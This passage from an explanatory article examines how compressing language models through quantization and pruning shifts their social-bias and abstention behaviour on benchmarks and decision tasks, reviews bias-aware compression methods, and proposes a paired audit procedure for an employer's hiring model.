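| "Unknown" | 76.4% | 63.1% |

Hua and colleagues' score for BBQ uses all three. With S stereotyped answers, A answers naming the other person, U "unknown" answers and N answers in total, it is:

(1 − U/N) × (2S/(S + A) − 1) = (S − A)/N

By this score, Rath and Maliakkal's models barely changed, from 11.4 points (17.5 − 6.1) to 11.5 (24.2 − 12.7). The models gave more stereotyped answers because they named somebody more often, not because they leaned more strongly towards the stereotype.

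Rath and Maliakkal argue that quantization damages a model's ability to withhold judgment and makes it fall back on stereotypes from its original training. The averages support the first claim much better than the second, since the lost "unknown" answers divided almost evenly between the two people. The better score depends on how the model is used. If a system acts on every answer, the share of stereotyped answers better reflects how many people it wrongs. The difference between S and A shows whether one group fares worse than the other.

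### Models that stop answering or stop objecting

Quantization can also make a model answer "unknown" too often. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) tested ten models with five quantization methods. Of the 50 combinations, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original model. But in 20 of those 26, the quantized model also answered "unknown" more often when the question contained the answer.

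One test question describes an African truck driver who pays with a food-benefits card and a Hispanic one who has an exclusive credit card, then asks who has the exclusive card. The original SmolLM2 1.7B chose the African driver, and a compressed version replied that it couldn't tell. Both answers are wrong, but only the original's counts as biased. Across all the questions, the compressed version's share of biased answers fell by 15.1 percentage points and its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so a company looking at those two scores would have seen much less bias with almost no loss of accuracy. Like the refusals that hide a model's preferences, wrong "can't tell" answers make the model look fairer than it is.

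The wording of the prompt could also reverse the result. Paxton and colleagues tried five wordings, and biased answers changed in the same direction under all five in only 14 of the 50 combinations. Two research teams could therefore test the same compressed model on the same questions and disagree about whether compression had made it more biased.

Multiple-choice tests also can't show what a model writes without a list of options. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, asked models to continue articles that opened with a stereotype. At full precision, Qwen3.6-27B challenged the stereotype, corrected it or declined to continue in 86% of its answers, and Gemma-4-31B did so in 63%. These shares stayed within 5 percentage points of their full-precision values down to 4 bits per weight. In the four versions stored at 2.8 bits or fewer, they fell by 25 to 54 points.

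Some of the heavily compressed versions mostly repeated the opening and stopped, while others kept writing and endorsed the stereotype. A 1-bit model trained from Qwen endorsed the stereotype in 28% of its answers, up from 8%, yet it still refused nearly all directly harmful requests. A company that tested only refusals would have missed the change. A multiple-choice bias test would have shown an 8-point drop in accuracy, but not that the model had stopped objecting to stereotypes.

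Ferrara found two problems that could affect anyone repeating this test. When a model repeated the opening words supplied by the test, one of the two AI judges sometimes counted the repetition as an endorsement. Also, the two versions labelled "3-bit" stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight, so studies that rely on file labels may be comparing different amounts of compression. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, so the stability at 4 bits does not contradict Rath and Maliakkal's results at 3 bits.

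### Building the repair into the compression

Better compression methods run sample text through the model and choose the new weights so that each layer's output changes as little as possible, rather than rounding or deleting each weight separately. Two methods add a condition about groups of people to this calculation.

The first, by Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, adapts a quantization method called GPTQ. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, such as one about women drivers and the same one about men. Let W be a layer's original weights, W′ the rounded ones, and X₀ and X₁ the activations that the two sentences produce. The method looks for the W′ that minimises:

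‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖² + α‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖²

The first two terms keep the layer's output close to the original's for both sentences. The third shrinks the difference between the two outputs, and α sets the weight of this third term.

Suppose one weight is 0.32 and the nearest values available are 0.2 and 0.4. Its input is 1 for the sentence about women and 0 for the one about men. Ordinary rounding picks 0.4, which is closer. With α = 0.1, the total for 0.4 is 0.08² + 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.0224, and the total for 0.2 is 0.12² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.0184. Fair-GPTQ would therefore pick 0.2, giving up some accuracy in the weight to make the layer respond less to the person's sex. (The real method also adjusts the other weights to compensate.)

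The second method, *Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar approach to pruning. Its extra term penalises any change in the difference between the two outputs. This is meant to preserve the original model's treatment of the groups, whereas Fair-GPTQ is meant to bring the two outputs closer together. Debias-SparseGPT is therefore not designed to remove bias that the original model already has.

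Both papers used UnQover, a set of questions that, like BBQ's ambiguous questions, don't give enough information to determine an answer. The table shows how often models correctly declined to choose one.

| Model and compression | Original | Standard method | Bias-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 4 bits | 35.6% | 33.3% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 4 bits | 30.1% | 14.0% | 26.7% |
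| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 4 bits | 73.1% | 71.7% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one weight in four removed | 30.1% | 35.6% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, one weight in four removed | 73.2% | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, two weights in four removed | 73.2% | 28.5% | 24.9% |

The gains are large for some models and tiny for others, and they come with worse general performance. Fair-GPTQ raised Mistral's perplexity from 5.88 with standard quantization to 6.29, and lowered its score on a science test from 78.5% to 75.1%. The results also depend on the strength of the penalty, α. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.25 increased Mistral's UnQover score to 75.5%, but at 0.5 the score dropped to 39.5%. Applying the method to only the first tenth of the layers reduced the score on questions about race from 35.1% to 20.7%. In OPT, an older model, bias about nationality and gender decreased on questions that did contain the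 answer, while bias about disability and race increased.

Debias-SparseGPT did worse than standard pruning in the last row, where it removed two of every four neighbouring weights. The researchers measured a speed-up for this pattern, from 28 to 73 tokens per second. The sentence pairs were apparently too narrow a sample for such heavy pruning. Adding 256 ordinary dialogues raised Debias-SparseGPT's score to 47.3%, compared with 42.5% for standard pruning with the same dialogues. This was still far below the original model's 73.2%, and the pruned model's score on a broad knowledge test had fallen from 68.7% to 54.2%.

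Paxton and colleagues' results also suggest caution, because a model can do well on UnQover by answering "unknown" to every question. The knowledge scores show that these models still answered other questions, but not that they could recognise when a question about race or gender had a clear answer. The OPT results address this for one model. Neither paper tested whether its method made hiring or lending decisions fairer.

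### The evaluation gap

The models and tasks that researchers test differ from those that affect people. According to Ferrara, developers evaluate the full-precision model before a release, although many users download a compressed one. Specialised models may come without any bias results. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) examined models that developers sell or publish for making quick decisions inside other software, and found no bias measurements in the descriptions and announcements checked. Two of the makers warn against using their models for important decisions.

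Overall scores can miss even obvious problems. *Compress and Compare* (Boggust, Sivaraman et al., 2024) describes a team that quantized a model for locating objects in images and did not notice that its output jittered until they ran it on a device for a demonstration. The paper also presents a tool that lets engineers compare the predictions of several compressed models case by case.

Studies have also tested a narrow range of models. The largest had 14 billion parameters in Hua and colleagues' study and 31 billion in Ferrara's. Most studies apply one kind of compression at a time, whereas a company might distil a model, prune the student and then store its weights in 4 bits each. Rath and Maliakkal point out that nobody has studied what happens when a quantized model, with whatever biases it picked up, serves as the teacher for another. Debias-SparseGPT's software lets users combine it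 with quantization, but the paper reports results for pruning alone.

Most importantly, questions about a taxi or a truck driver don't require a model to make a decision about anybody. Audits that compare a compressed model with its original on hiring or lending decisions are hard to find. Hua and colleagues came closest. They asked models to predict whether borrowers would default, using 1,000 questions based on old German credit records, and varied the borrower's age or gender. Overall fairness scores hardly changed after quantization. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result may not apply to a real lender, which would use a longer application, its own instructions and probably a different model.

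Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used a better test in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They gave four language models 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model received every application twice, once unchanged and once with the neighbourhood's figures replaced by those of a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same. For applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions.

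Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions between the two versions of the applications. But when it denied both versions, it tended to list more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood, which would give that applicant more to fix before reapplying. Running the same pairs through a 4-bit copy of each model would show how compression affects the decisions and the reasons.

Results from speech recognition hint at what such tests might find. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that pruning half the weights of a widely used transcription model more than doubled one of its gaps between Black and Asian speakers. Distillation narrowed the gaps between accents but widened an ethnic gap in one pair of models. The choice of compression method therefore affected which speakers got good transcripts, as well as the speed of transcription.

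### A paired test for a compressed model

Compression is one of the easier causes of bias to isolate because a model, unlike a manager, can be compared with an earlier copy of itself. Quantization leaves the training data and the prompt unchanged, so if the original and compressed models treat the same files differently, the compression is responsible.

Suppose an employer wants to use a 4-bit model to decide whom to interview. It could test the model as follows.

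1. Use the exact compressed file, software and instructions that will run in practice, and work out the real number of bits per weight from the size of the file.
2. Collect 2,000 real applications and write two versions of each that differ only in one trait, such as a name typical of Black or White applicants. Repeat this for sex, age and likely proxies, as Agarwal and colleagues did with neighbourhoods.
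3. Give every version to the original model and to the compressed one, under several wordings of the instructions. Record the final decision and not just the probabilities behind it. When Havinga made one model guess who had written a child's neutral phrase, the average probability of "girl" rather than "boy" was 59%, but 89% of the answers that named one of the two were "girl".
4. Run the original twice. One of the models Havinga tested changed its decision on 135 of 9,450 identical requests, and an auditor could mistake such noise for an effect of compression.
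5. Count refusals, "unknown" answers and unreadable answers separately, and compare the reasons the model gives to each group. Add some applications that lack essential information, to see whether the compressed model still recognises that it can't decide.
6. For each model, count the pairs in which only one version got an interview, and apply McNemar's test. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found 22 such pairs among 1,500 loan applications, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black one, which is well within chance.
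7. Compare the two models' gaps, and count the interviews that each group gained and lost.

The results for one trait and one wording might look like this.

| | White name | Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews from the original | 800 | 780 |
| Lost after compression | 90 | 130 |
| Gained after compression | 110 | 90 |
| Interviews from the compressed model | 820 | 740 |

The overall interview rate has barely fallen, from 39.5% to 39%, but the gap between the groups has grown from 1 percentage point to 4. If flips in the two versions of an application are independent, the 95% interval for this 3-point increase is about 1 to 5 points. Applications for the same job are not fully independent of each other, so the employer should calculate the interval by resampling whole job postings, as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* did.

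The employer should also decide on the largest acceptable change before seeing any results. Under Ferrara's rule, a compressed model fails if its endorsement of stereotypes rises by at least 3 points and the interval lies above zero. This rule is too lenient for hiring, because a test with too few applications would rarely fail a model. It would be safer to approve the model only if the whole interval lies within 3 points of zero. With 2,000 pairs and as many flips as in the table, a model whose gap hadn't changed would pass, since its interval would run from about −2 to 2. With 500 pairs, the interval would be twice as wide, so the employer would have to collect more applications before approving the model.

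The model in the table fails the test. An 8-bit version would be sensible to try next, since it changed much less in Hua and colleagues' study, but it would have to pass the same test.
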